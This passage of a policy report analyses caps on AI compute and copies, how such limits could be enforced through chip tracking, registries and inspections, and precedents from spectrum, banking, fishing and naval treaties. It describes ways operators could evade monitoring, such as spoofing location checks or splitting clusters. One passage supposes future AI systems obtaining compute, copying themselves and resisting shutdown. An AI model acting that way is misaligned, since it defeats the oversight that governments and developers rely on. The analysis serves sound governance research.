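A cap on each company's share of compute would have to be lower than 20% to spread ownership more widely than today, because five companies with 20% each would comply and together own all of it. The five largest owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of all compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

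The effect of a cap on a company's share of compute also depends on whether the share is measured against the world's compute or a country's. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, so under a global cap a single company could own every AI chip in China and remain far below the limit. A national cap would prevent this, but it might force a small country with two or three data centres to find more owners than it needs.

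A share cap also ties each company's growth to its rivals' growth. Under a 20% cap, a company may own one unit for every four that the others own together. A leader at its limit would benefit if its rivals grew, but they could hold it back by not growing.

Published proposals to cap one company's share of all compute are hard to find. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* recommends breaking up companies that own several stages of the supply chain, scrutinizing mergers more closely and adopting rules against discriminatory treatment, but it does not propose a share cap.

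The nearest official example is a US export rule of January 2025, since rescinded, which divided countries into tiers. According to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, companies with one type of authorisation could send no more than 25% of their total AI computing power to middle-tier countries. Another type came with absolute limits for each company in each country.

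The 25% limit restricted where a company could put its chips but did not limit its dominance. A company with 4 million chips could send 1 million to the middle tier, and if it grew to 8 million it could send 2 million. Brookings objected that the limit would dramatically shrink the market available abroad.

In March 2026, US officials considered basing chip export licences on how much computing power a buyer planned to acquire, according to Fudan University. They withdrew the proposal before formally issuing it. Like a ceiling on computing power, the rule would have applied to the absolute size of a purchase.

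The January 2025 rule also set caps for whole countries. ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) argued that a chip seller could hardly know whether its next sale would take a country over the cap, unless a government office reviewed every sale, including those by foreign firms. A share cap would create the same problem, since no company knows exactly how much compute its rivals have. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing an official total each quarter and using it to set limits for the next, but the regulator would still need reports from every large owner.

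### A cap or a tax

A government could tax compute instead of limiting it. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two kinds of policy in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A tax fixes the cost of an extra unit but leaves the amount uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. The choice matters because the government does not know exactly how much companies value compute. If it did, it could get the same result either way.

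Suppose companies use compute until the next unit is worth no more to them than the tax. In an ordinary year, the value of the next unit in dollars is 100 minus the number of units already in use. In a boom, it is 120 minus that number. The two kinds of year are equally likely, and the government must choose its policy in advance. The table shows how many units companies use.

| | Tax of $40 | Tax of $50 | Cap of 70 |
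|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Boom | 80 | 70 | 70 |

If every unit does $40 of harm, the $40 tax is better than the cap, because companies then use a unit only if it is worth more than the harm it does. Under the cap, they use ten units too many in an ordinary year and ten too few in a boom, which costs society an average of $50 a year.

Now suppose compute does no harm up to 70 units, but any more causes a disaster. The $40 tax fails to prevent the disaster in the first boom. The $50 tax prevents it, but also deters the use of 20 harmless units in every ordinary year. The cap of 70 prevents it without blocking any harmless use in an ordinary year.

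When values and harms change along straight lines, Weitzman's general result is:

advantage of the tax = σ² × (b − h) ÷ 2b²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the value of compute is, b is how fast the value of an extra unit falls as companies use more, and h is how fast the harm from an extra unit rises. If the harm rises faster than the value falls, the result is negative and the cap is better. In the example with steady harm, σ² is 100, b is 1 and h is 0, which gives the $50 above.

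The cap is therefore safer if harm rises steeply past some level, but the government has to know roughly where that level is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, and passing it would cost $4,000. Each unit above 50 then adds an expected $40 of harm, so expected harm rises steadily across that range and the $40 tax is again the better policy. If passing the level would instead cost $1 million, each unit above 50 adds an expected $10,000 of harm. Hardly any use of compute would justify that, so a cap of 50 is better. The argument for a cap is strongest when the possible harm is enormous, such as a permanent seizure of power, even if nobody knows exactly how much compute would make it possible.

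Lower wages are a more gradual harm, and a tax has advantages in dealing with them. In the earlier wage example, a cap of ten copies kept the wage at $30 and gave the owners a profit of $280 an hour. A tax of $28 an hour on the compute each copy uses would also lead to ten copies and a wage of $30, but the government would receive the $280, as it would if it auctioned the permits under the cap.

The cap and the tax would have different effects if the economy grew. If the wage became 130 minus the number of workers, owners who paid the tax would run 40 copies and the wage would stay at $30. Under the cap, they would still run 10 copies and the wage would rise to $60. The government would have to raise the tax to $58 to get the same result.

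The richest company could still dominate under a flat tax or a cap on total compute, because it could afford to pay the most tax or buy the most permits. A tax could discourage dominance if its rate rose with a company's share of compute, for example from $40 a unit to $80 on everything above 10% of the total. A company that valued control over a market or a government highly enough would still pay, so only a cap on each company's share would rule out dominance.

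## How limits on copies and compute could be enforced

To enforce a limit on copies or compute, a regulator has to know where the chips are and who uses them, and may also have to know what the chips are doing. A ceiling on running capacity requires the least information, because the regulator can count an owner's chips and multiply by their speed. To enforce a ceiling on training, the regulator must also distinguish training from other work. To enforce a cap on instances, it must see how the owner divides work among them, which is the hardest to check and reveals the most about the owner's business.

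The table shows how far each method of enforcement had come by early December 2026.

| Method | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | To find chips that have left their approved site | Nvidia uses software for this on some chips, and a US legal duty is before Congress |
| Chip registry | To record who owns each chip | A design, apart from some partial reporting duties |
| Customer checks by data centres | To find out who rents computing power | In force under US export rules, for customers from certain countries |
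| Proof of workload | To confirm what a chip has run | Laboratory tests |
| Hardware licences | To stop a chip that lacks permission | A design |
| Inspection between states | To confirm that other countries keep to a treaty | A design, with precedents in nuclear arms control |

### Why chips are easier to track than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons to regulate chips instead of data, algorithms or models. Large AI data centres need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, which can't be copied the way files can. Officials can measure computing power, and very few companies can make the chips.

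CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says Taiwan's TSMC accounted for over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. It also reports an allegation that China's Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Monitoring a single dominant chipmaker is of little use if the chipmaker does not know who its customers are.

### Location checks and registries

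A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a signal. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, so if the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Satellite positioning would be less reliable, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, because the signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and can be forged.

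The weak point in location verification is the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. Another device near the landmark could then respond in its place while the chip ran in another country. They propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their prototype did this with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

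People in the industry disagree about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could carry out the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Foster's claim is plausible, since engineers have already demonstrated timed checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

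IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, estimated that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It recommends combining timed checks with physical inspections, and argues that the weaknesses of location checks have had too little attention. An unplugged chip cannot answer a signal, for example, so an inspector would have to look for it in person.

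On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. The software was optional when Nvidia first described it. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if each chip were equivalent to three H100s, together they would make up less than 2% of the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated were operating at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

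The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but Congress has not yet passed that bill.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, found two weaknesses in the March version of the text. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and it could choose "periodic" audits, which might give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrived. The Act has a larger gap as a way to enforce a cap or throttle, because it covers only chips in foreign countries and so would not help a regulator count an American company's chips in Texas.

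A registry would have to list the owner of every chip and record each resale. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes owners. Some governments already collect part of this information. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a November 2026 US rule under which chips for American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require monthly reports but no licence. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

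### Checks on who rents computing power

A company that owns no chips can rent them, so enforcing a limit on each company's use of compute requires information from cloud providers. The same US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, comes closest to requiring this information. BIS, the agency that administers US export controls, says the rule should prevent companies from avoiding the controls by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026).

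The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from China or other restricted countries. TPP is a measure of chip speed used in export law, and 12 million units equals about 750 H100s. At the rate in the earlier cluster example, that many chips could run up to 22,500 instances.

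Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later begins to serve a restricted customer.

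Enforcing a limit on each company's compute would similarly require tracing each customer to its ultimate parent and adding up what it uses. But the BIS rule adds up compute only within one data centre or across "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres would apparently stay below the threshold at every one. This matters more for a workforce of AI agents that can work separately than for a large training run, which needs its chips to work together. To limit such a workforce, a legislature would have to count compute across all of a customer's sites.

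### Proof of what a chip has run

Customer records do not show what a chip has done. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can sign a statement about the software it has run. Such a statement might confirm, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the method still needs research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips. It cites an assessment that detailed checks are not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data.

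Other researchers take measurements from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electrical current a chip draws to check whether it is doing the work its operator has declared. The measurements come from a single Nvidia H200, so they do not show whether the method would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips and an operator trying to deceive inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster. This would suit countries that do not trust each other's chips, although inspectors would still have to interpret the recordings.

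An operator could disguise forbidden work as permitted work, much as users sometimes trick chatbots into breaking their rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses this danger and a subtler one, in which a violator does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and uses a large monitored cluster only for training.

Most of this work is about distinguishing permitted inference from forbidden training. A replication cap would also require inspectors to count the sessions within that inference, which is a strong practical reason to limit the computing capacity for running models instead of the number of copies.

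### Licences enforced in hardware

The metered licences described earlier would let a regulator stop a chip, not just observe it, but they are still only a design. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes a more limited control, under which new chips would have to prove their location in order to work.

The Chip Security Act would not require chips to have a mechanism that hinders their functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to a clause quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The fund, which supports the Act, describes this as a ban on kill switches, but the quoted wording would not stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily. Nvidia opposes the idea, arguing that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature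 in Exported Chips* (2025).

A law that required hardware licences would still leave older chips without them. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip has the licensing mechanism, older chips will make up 38% of the total after one year and 6% after three. Rapid growth therefore makes hardware licences more effective against a company that needs a large share of the world's compute. They would be less effective against someone who needs only a few thousand chips, because older chips would remain available for as long as they worked.

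### Inspection between states

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses how an international agreement on AI could set a threshold in total FLOP or in FLOP per second, and why it must also say which types of chip it covers. Under the regime that Barnett describes, states would then take four steps:

1. Each state moves every cluster above a certain size into a monitored data centre.
2. Inspectors follow chip production, so that new chips go only to these data centres.
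3. Monitoring equipment and inspectors check that nobody uses the chips for forbidden training.
4. Each state lets the others verify all this, including that it has no large secret clusters.

Barnett finds a precedent for inspections between rivals in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other. But counting chips tells inspectors less than counting missiles, because the same chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work. If states did not trust the monitoring, Barnett suggests that as a last resort they could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, though they would also lose the benefits of using AI.

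States might also refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Satellite images, power use and purchase records could still provide some evidence about those sites.

### The argument of *The Closing Window*

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to do so. Barnett first argues that training an advanced model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Governments therefore have a much better chance of preventing the training of a dangerous model than of controlling it once it exists.

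Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose this chance, in four groups:

- **Hardware.** Chips spread too widely to find, more factories learn to make them, or owners defeat the monitoring.
- **Training thresholds.** Better methods let developers train dangerous models with less compute, or spread one training run across many small clusters.
- **Dangerous models.** Someone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe or build one that can, and the weights spread.
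- **Politics.** Society comes to depend on AI, companies lobby against restraint, or states refuse inspections.

He rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new methods of building AI, and the three that involve dangerous models. He rates another six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies.

The evidence is strongest for hardware and training methods. Barnett cites chip smuggling, rapid growth in the number of chips in smaller countries and published research on training across separate sites. The evidence about dangerous models is more speculative because it depends on what future systems can do. Barnett makes a good case that deleting such a model would not be enough. Training creates many copies of the weights on different chips, and nobody has found a way to prove to another state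 that every copy is gone.

*The Closing Window* gives no date by which governments must act. Barnett writes that nobody knows how widely chips can spread before tracking fails, and that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He concludes that they should act early, by tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, paying for research on monitoring and requiring companies to report what their systems can do. He expects these measures to cost little compared with a halt. But the same reasoning would support early action in any year, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend now. His institute also favours an eventual international halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the means to carry one out an "Off Switch", and list as an open question which compute it would have to cover.

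The paper is mainly about catastrophes that one dangerous model could cause. A regulator that wants to prevent concentrated power has an easier task in one respect, because an AI workforce has to be large to matter. In the earlier cluster example, a million instances need at least 33,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster draws about 47 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. A government that controls its own power stations could hide it more easily.

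### How a fixed ceiling erodes

As AI becomes more efficient, the same amount of compute does more work. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. These estimates are for training, so a limit on the capacity to run models needs a separate estimate of how quickly running them becomes more efficient.

By Epoch AI's figures, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that the compute needed per agent fell by a factor of roughly 1.77. This estimate covers a single year, and the fall would be steeper for agents of fixed ability if people moved to larger models during that year.

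The table shows how much more work the same ceiling would allow at different rates.

| Yearly fall in compute per unit of work | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.77 times | 1.77 times | 3.1 times | 5.5 times |
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 6 times | 6 times | 36 times | 216 times |
| 60 times | 60 times | 3,600 times | 216,000 times |

If a fixed ceiling on the compute used to run AI allows a million instances today, it would allow 27 million after three years if the compute needed per instance fell to a third each year, and 5.5 million at the lowest rate of decline. To prevent this, the regulator would have to estimate the rate correctly and lower the ceiling every year, and owners would have to switch off chips that had been legal the year before. If the regulator cut the ceiling to a third each year while the compute needed fell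 to a sixth, the permitted work would still double every year.

Erosion also makes forbidden training possible on smaller clusters. Suppose a treaty monitors every cluster of more than 100 chips, and a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train. The number of chips needed has to fall by a factor of a thousand before someone can train the model unmonitored in the same time. That would take about six years if the number fell threefold each year, but less than two years if it fell 60-fold each year.

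Efficiency gains do less to weaken a cap on each company's share of total compute. If every company's chips become three times as productive, a company with 20% of the compute can still do about 20% of the work. Its share of the work would grow only if it kept the better methods to itself.

### Open-weight models, small clusters and hidden data centres

No regulator can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. He thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running such a model if it proved dangerous. A US export rule briefly created a category for the weights of some AI models, but the government never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

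How well a replication cap works for open-weight models depends on who has to obey it. A cap on the developer would be useless, because the developer does not know how many copies are running and cannot shut them down. A limit on whoever owns or rents the chips would still work against large users, because a company needs just as many chips to run a million copies of an open-weight model as to run a million copies of its own. It would miss someone with two servers, who could do harm but could hardly replace a country's workforce.

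Small clusters are exempt partly by design. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves consumer chips out of its analysis, and Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators exclude small-scale computing. An owner could exploit this by dividing a large operation into many small clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to hinder training across them, but that would not stop agents that work separately. He also suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would make tracking easier but send more business to the largest cloud companies.

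AI systems could exploit the same gaps themselves. Barnett considers it possible that future systems, though not current ones, could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and resist shutdown without human help.

Foreign data centres are a more immediate problem. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* relays a Bloomberg report that restricted Nvidia chips had been found in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. A location check might have revealed the move, but only if the chips had a working tracking mechanism and someone had acted on the result. Barnett adds that governments may secretly stockpile chips if they expect a treaty to restrict chips later.

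### Privacy and abuse

The information needed to enforce a limit is also useful to spies, competitors and police. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring chips could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets and concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. A government could use a list of customers to find out which newspaper or opposition party had rented computing power, and a rival could learn how a company trains its models from records of its workloads.

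Foreign buyers may also suspect that tracking is a cover for control. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. A buyer that doubts such a denial has a reason to develop its own chips, which would be outside any system that relies on Nvidia.

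The methods differ in how much they reveal. A timed location check reveals only a chip's approximate location, not the data it processes. CSET recommends that a government-certified independent body run the servers used for these checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Checks on workloads carry greater risks, so researchers are looking for methods that confirm one fact, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit, without revealing anything else.

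Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards:

- Leave small-scale computing, and computing that has nothing to do with AI, outside the rules.
- Develop and use methods that protect privacy.
- Use controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.
- Review regularly which chips the rules cover.
- Give those affected legal and procedural protection against misuse of the controls.

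The definition of covered chips needs regular review because ordinary computers keep getting faster, and a rule that covers only data-centre chips today could cover home computers in ten years. The exemption for small-scale computing protects the most people, since most individuals never rent hundreds of AI chips, but it also leaves small clusters unmonitored. A legislature worried mainly about concentrated power can accept that gap more easily than one worried about a single dangerous model.

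## Number caps and speed limits in other fields

No country is known to have capped the number of AI copies or any company's share of compute, so most of the evidence about such limits comes from other fields. Governments have capped radio frequencies, bank mergers, fishing quotas and battleships. A stock exchange and a chip company have slowed their own customers. The results depended on what each rule measured, who had to comply and how they adapted.

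| Limit | Measure | Who had to comply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spectrum cap, 1994 | Radio spectrum held in one area | Mobile operators | Abolished in 2003 |
| US bank limits, 1994 and 2010 | Share of all deposits or liabilities | Financial companies that merge | In force |
| Alaska halibut limits, 1995 | Share of the quota per owner, catch per boat | Quota owners and boats | In force, with the boat limit lifted in some areas |
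| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship tonnage | Five navies | Ended in 1936 |
| IEX delay, 2016 | Time before an order arrives | Traders on one stock exchange | In force |
| Nvidia mining limit, 2021 | Speed at one kind of mining | Buyers of some new graphics cards | Dropped in 2022 |
| US chip export limit, 2022 | Calculating speed and chip-to-chip speed | Sellers of chips to China | Rewritten in 2023 |

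### Radio spectrum

Mobile operators in the United States need government licences for the radio frequencies they use. In 1994 the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, barred any operator from holding more than 45 megahertz (MHz) of mobile-phone spectrum in one area. The cap applied to about 180 MHz of spectrum in each area, which left room for at least four operators. The FCC later raised the limit to 55 MHz, first in rural areas and then everywhere, and abolished it on 1 January 2003.

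The FCC had to settle details of its spectrum cap that would also arise with a cap on compute. Its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002) explains that a newer type of licence overlapped with an older one if at least 10% of the people in the newer licence's area also lived in the older one's. Passive institutional investors could own up to 40% of an operator without its spectrum counting as theirs. A cap on compute would need a similar rule for investors who own part of an AI company.

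In 1994 customers in nearly every area could choose between only two mobile operators. By the end of 2000, three quarters of Americans lived in counties with at least five. Mobile-phone prices fell by 12.3% that year, while prices in general rose by 3.4%. The cap does not account for all of this change, because the FCC also released 120 MHz of new spectrum in this period. But the two existing operators in each area already held 25 MHz each, so under the cap each could buy only 20 MHz more, which left most of the new licences to others.

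Operators found few ways around the cap. Some argued that they could use frequencies that the FCC did not count, but the FCC found most of these unsuitable for a full mobile service. The large operators therefore concentrated on getting the cap repealed. *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001) reports that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream, all at or near the limit in several markets, welcomed the FCC's 3–1 vote to end it. The Bush administration had asked for repeal in a letter from NTIA (2001), its telecommunications agency. Leap, a small operator, wanted to keep the cap because it feared that larger rivals would take the spectrum it needed. One large operator told RCR Wireless, a trade publication, that it had originally supported the cap but now thought there was enough competition.

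The FCC agreed that competition was strong enough. It also wanted to judge each deal individually, because a fixed limit might block a merger that would benefit the public. Supporters of the cap replied that a fixed limit is quicker to apply and does not require companies to disclose sensitive data about customers and market shares. Both arguments would also apply to a cap on compute.

The FCC replaced the cap with a "screen", a threshold above which it looked at a deal more closely. According to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Hangover*, the FCC later raised this threshold to 95 MHz, partly because it had begun to count another band. Large mergers soon followed the end of the cap. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, Sprint bought Nextel in 2005 and Verizon bought Alltel in 2008. A chart in the Department of Justice's *Spectrum Concentration Resulting From The Cingular-AWE Merger* shows Cingular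 with about 130 MHz in the market where it held the most spectrum, more than twice the final cap. The cap might not have stopped these mergers, but it would have forced the companies to sell a lot of spectrum first.

*Enhanced Data Collection Could Help FCC Better Monitor Competition* (2010), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, measures the effect on concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The index is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, so four equal companies score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The average for local mobile markets rose from 2,151 in 2003 to 2,848 in 2008. The number of nationwide operators fell from six in 2001 to four by 2010, when those four had more than 90% of subscribers. A merger in 2020 left three.

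When Verizon and Alltel merged, regulators made them sell their assets, including licences, in 105 markets. But many of the licences were due to go to a subsidiary of AT&T, another very large carrier. Critics called this "spectrum swapping".

Customers did not obviously suffer. GAO found that wireless prices in 2010 were about half what they had been in 1999, although technical progress would have lowered them anyway. *Spectrum Concentration and Performance of the U.S. Wireless Industry* (Woroch, 2020) compared about 700 local markets in 2012 and 2013 and found that more people had mobile subscriptions where fewer companies held the spectrum. Woroch suggests that operators with more spectrum offered faster and more reliable networks. The study shows only a correlation, however. And because operators mostly charged the same prices nationwide, comparing local markets could not show whether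 national concentration had raised prices everywhere.

Neither finding provides much evidence about power. A customer may be content with three operators and a low bill, but low prices don't address a government's dependence on one of three AI companies.

The total amount of spectrum also changed slowly, and the FCC knew who held every licence because it had issued them. No operator could make more spectrum, whereas AI companies can buy newly made chips. If a government set a fixed ceiling equal to a quarter of the world's current compute, and the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the ceiling would be below 10% of the total after one year.

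### American banks

A 1994 law bars US banks from using mergers to gain more than 10% of the country's deposits, or more than 30% of the deposits in any one state. The national limit remains in force, but each state may change or abolish its own. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, more than 15 states dropped theirs in about a decade, often at the request of bank lobbyists.

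After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress added a limit on liabilities, which include deposits and most other money that a financial company owes. The Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014) put the limit into effect by barring a financial company from merging with or buying another if the combined company would have more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. The rule also bars a company at the limit from using merchant banking (buying stakes in other companies as investments) to get around it.

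The Federal Reserve publishes the total, so companies do not have to guess how large their rivals are. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Calculates Liability Concentration Limit* (2015) put the 2015 total at about $21.63 trillion and the limit at about $2.16 trillion. The result still depends on how liabilities are defined. A study by FSOC (2011), a council of US financial regulators, estimated how far liabilities under ordinary accounting rules differ from liabilities under the rules for bank capital.

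The limits have two large gaps. They apply only to mergers and takeovers, so a bank with 9.5% of deposits may not buy one with 1%, but it may attract enough new customers to reach 12%. They also have exceptions for emergencies. The law, as published on Justia, lets the Federal Reserve approve the purchase of a bank that has failed or is about to fail, and the older limit on deposits has a similar exception. In May 2023 JPMorgan Chase, which already held more than 10% of US deposits, bought the failed First Republic Bank.

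A limit on mergers copied directly to AI would hardly affect compute, because the largest owners grow mostly by buying chips and building data centres. Google could have reached its present quarter of the world's AI compute without a single merger. The exception for failing companies would matter more, because if a leading AI developer ran out of money, the companies most able to buy its chips and models would be the ones a share cap is meant to restrain.

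Bank regulators also have an advantage over AI regulators because banks regularly report their deposits and already need permission to merge, while no agency receives comparable reports of who uses how much compute.

### Alaska halibut

Halibut boats in Alaska used to race to catch as much as they could before the season closed. Since 1995, regulators have divided the annual catch among the owners of tradable quota shares. They gave the first shares to people with a record of past catches, so most newcomers have had to buy theirs.

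The rules limit how much quota one person may own and how much one boat may catch, because tradable shares could otherwise have ended up with a few large companies. OMB.report's *Supporting Statement Part A*, a government filing about the programme, says these caps protect small producers, part-time fishers and newcomers from excessive consolidation. This describes the purpose given by the agency in charge and doesn't measure the caps' effect.

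An ownership cap also does not ensure that owners do their own fishing. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Halibut Sablefish IFQ Program Review* (2016) examines quota held by companies, leasing, and "hired masters", skippers who catch the fish on an owner's behalf. A 1% cap requires at least 100 owners, but a few skippers could still catch much of the fish. Ownership and use are also separate in AI, where some leading developers rent most of their chips.

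Records of ownership can mislead too. A table from NOAA Fisheries, the federal fisheries agency, shows how much quota belongs to Alaskans, but it relies on the postal addresses that owners report, and the agency does not verify where they live. When an owner changes to an address in another state, it can look like a sale to someone there. A register of chips that relied on companies' unverified reports of who owned them would have the same weakness.

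The limits have also been easy to relax. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program in Alaska Federal Register Rules and Notices*, the agency removed the cap on each boat's halibut catch in four western areas for 2023 to 2027 to give the industry flexibility and stability while officials considered a longer-term change.

Halibut quotas are the closest match to the system that earlier chapters described for AI copies, with a fixed total and a limit per owner. But officials set the halibut total from the state of the fish stock, and they can check a boat's catch when it lands. The number of AI copies has no natural limit, and there is no equivalent point at which inspectors could count them.

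### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War the leading naval powers were building ever larger battleships. At a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, five of them agreed to stop. The treaty limited the total weight of their future battleship fleets to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (FCDO, 1924). No battleship could weigh more than 35,000 tons, so the United States and the British Empire could each have 15 ships of the maximum size, Japan 9, and France and Italy 5 each.

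Japan had a reason to accept a lower limit than the other two large navies. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, making it less of a threat in the Pacific.

The hardest bargaining was about ships that were nearly finished. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the compromise let Japan keep its new battleship Mutsu, the United States complete two ships that were over 90% built, and Britain build two new ones. Countries negotiating a ceiling on compute would probably have similar arguments over half-built data centres.

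The treaty did stop the battleship race for a time. Apart from two ships that Britain was allowed to build, Britain, the United States and Japan did not begin another battleship until 1937. But the treaty was much looser for cruisers, which are smaller and faster warships. It limited most other warships to 10,000 tons each (copy at the National Library of New Zealand) but did not limit how many cruisers a country could have. All five navies built cruisers at or near the maximum size, and a country could have built fifty of them, totaling half a million tons, without breaking the treaty.

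Eight years later, the London treaty of 1930 closed part of this gap. It extended the pause in building battleships to the end of 1936 and limited the total cruiser tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later.

Some breaches were easier to detect than others. A battleship spent three years in a shipyard, so nobody could build one secretly, but foreign observers could not easily tell whether a cruiser weighed 10,000 tons or 11,000. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the limit. An AI treaty might have the same problem, because satellites can spot a new data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing.

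A navy also needed years to replace a lost battleship, while someone with a stolen or hidden copy of an AI model's weights can make another in minutes. The treaty is therefore a better guide to limits on chips than to limits on copies. The comparison with chips is still imperfect, because battleships had no civilian use, whereas a government that limited chips would have to justify this to users such as hospitals and banks.

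### A delay on a stock exchange

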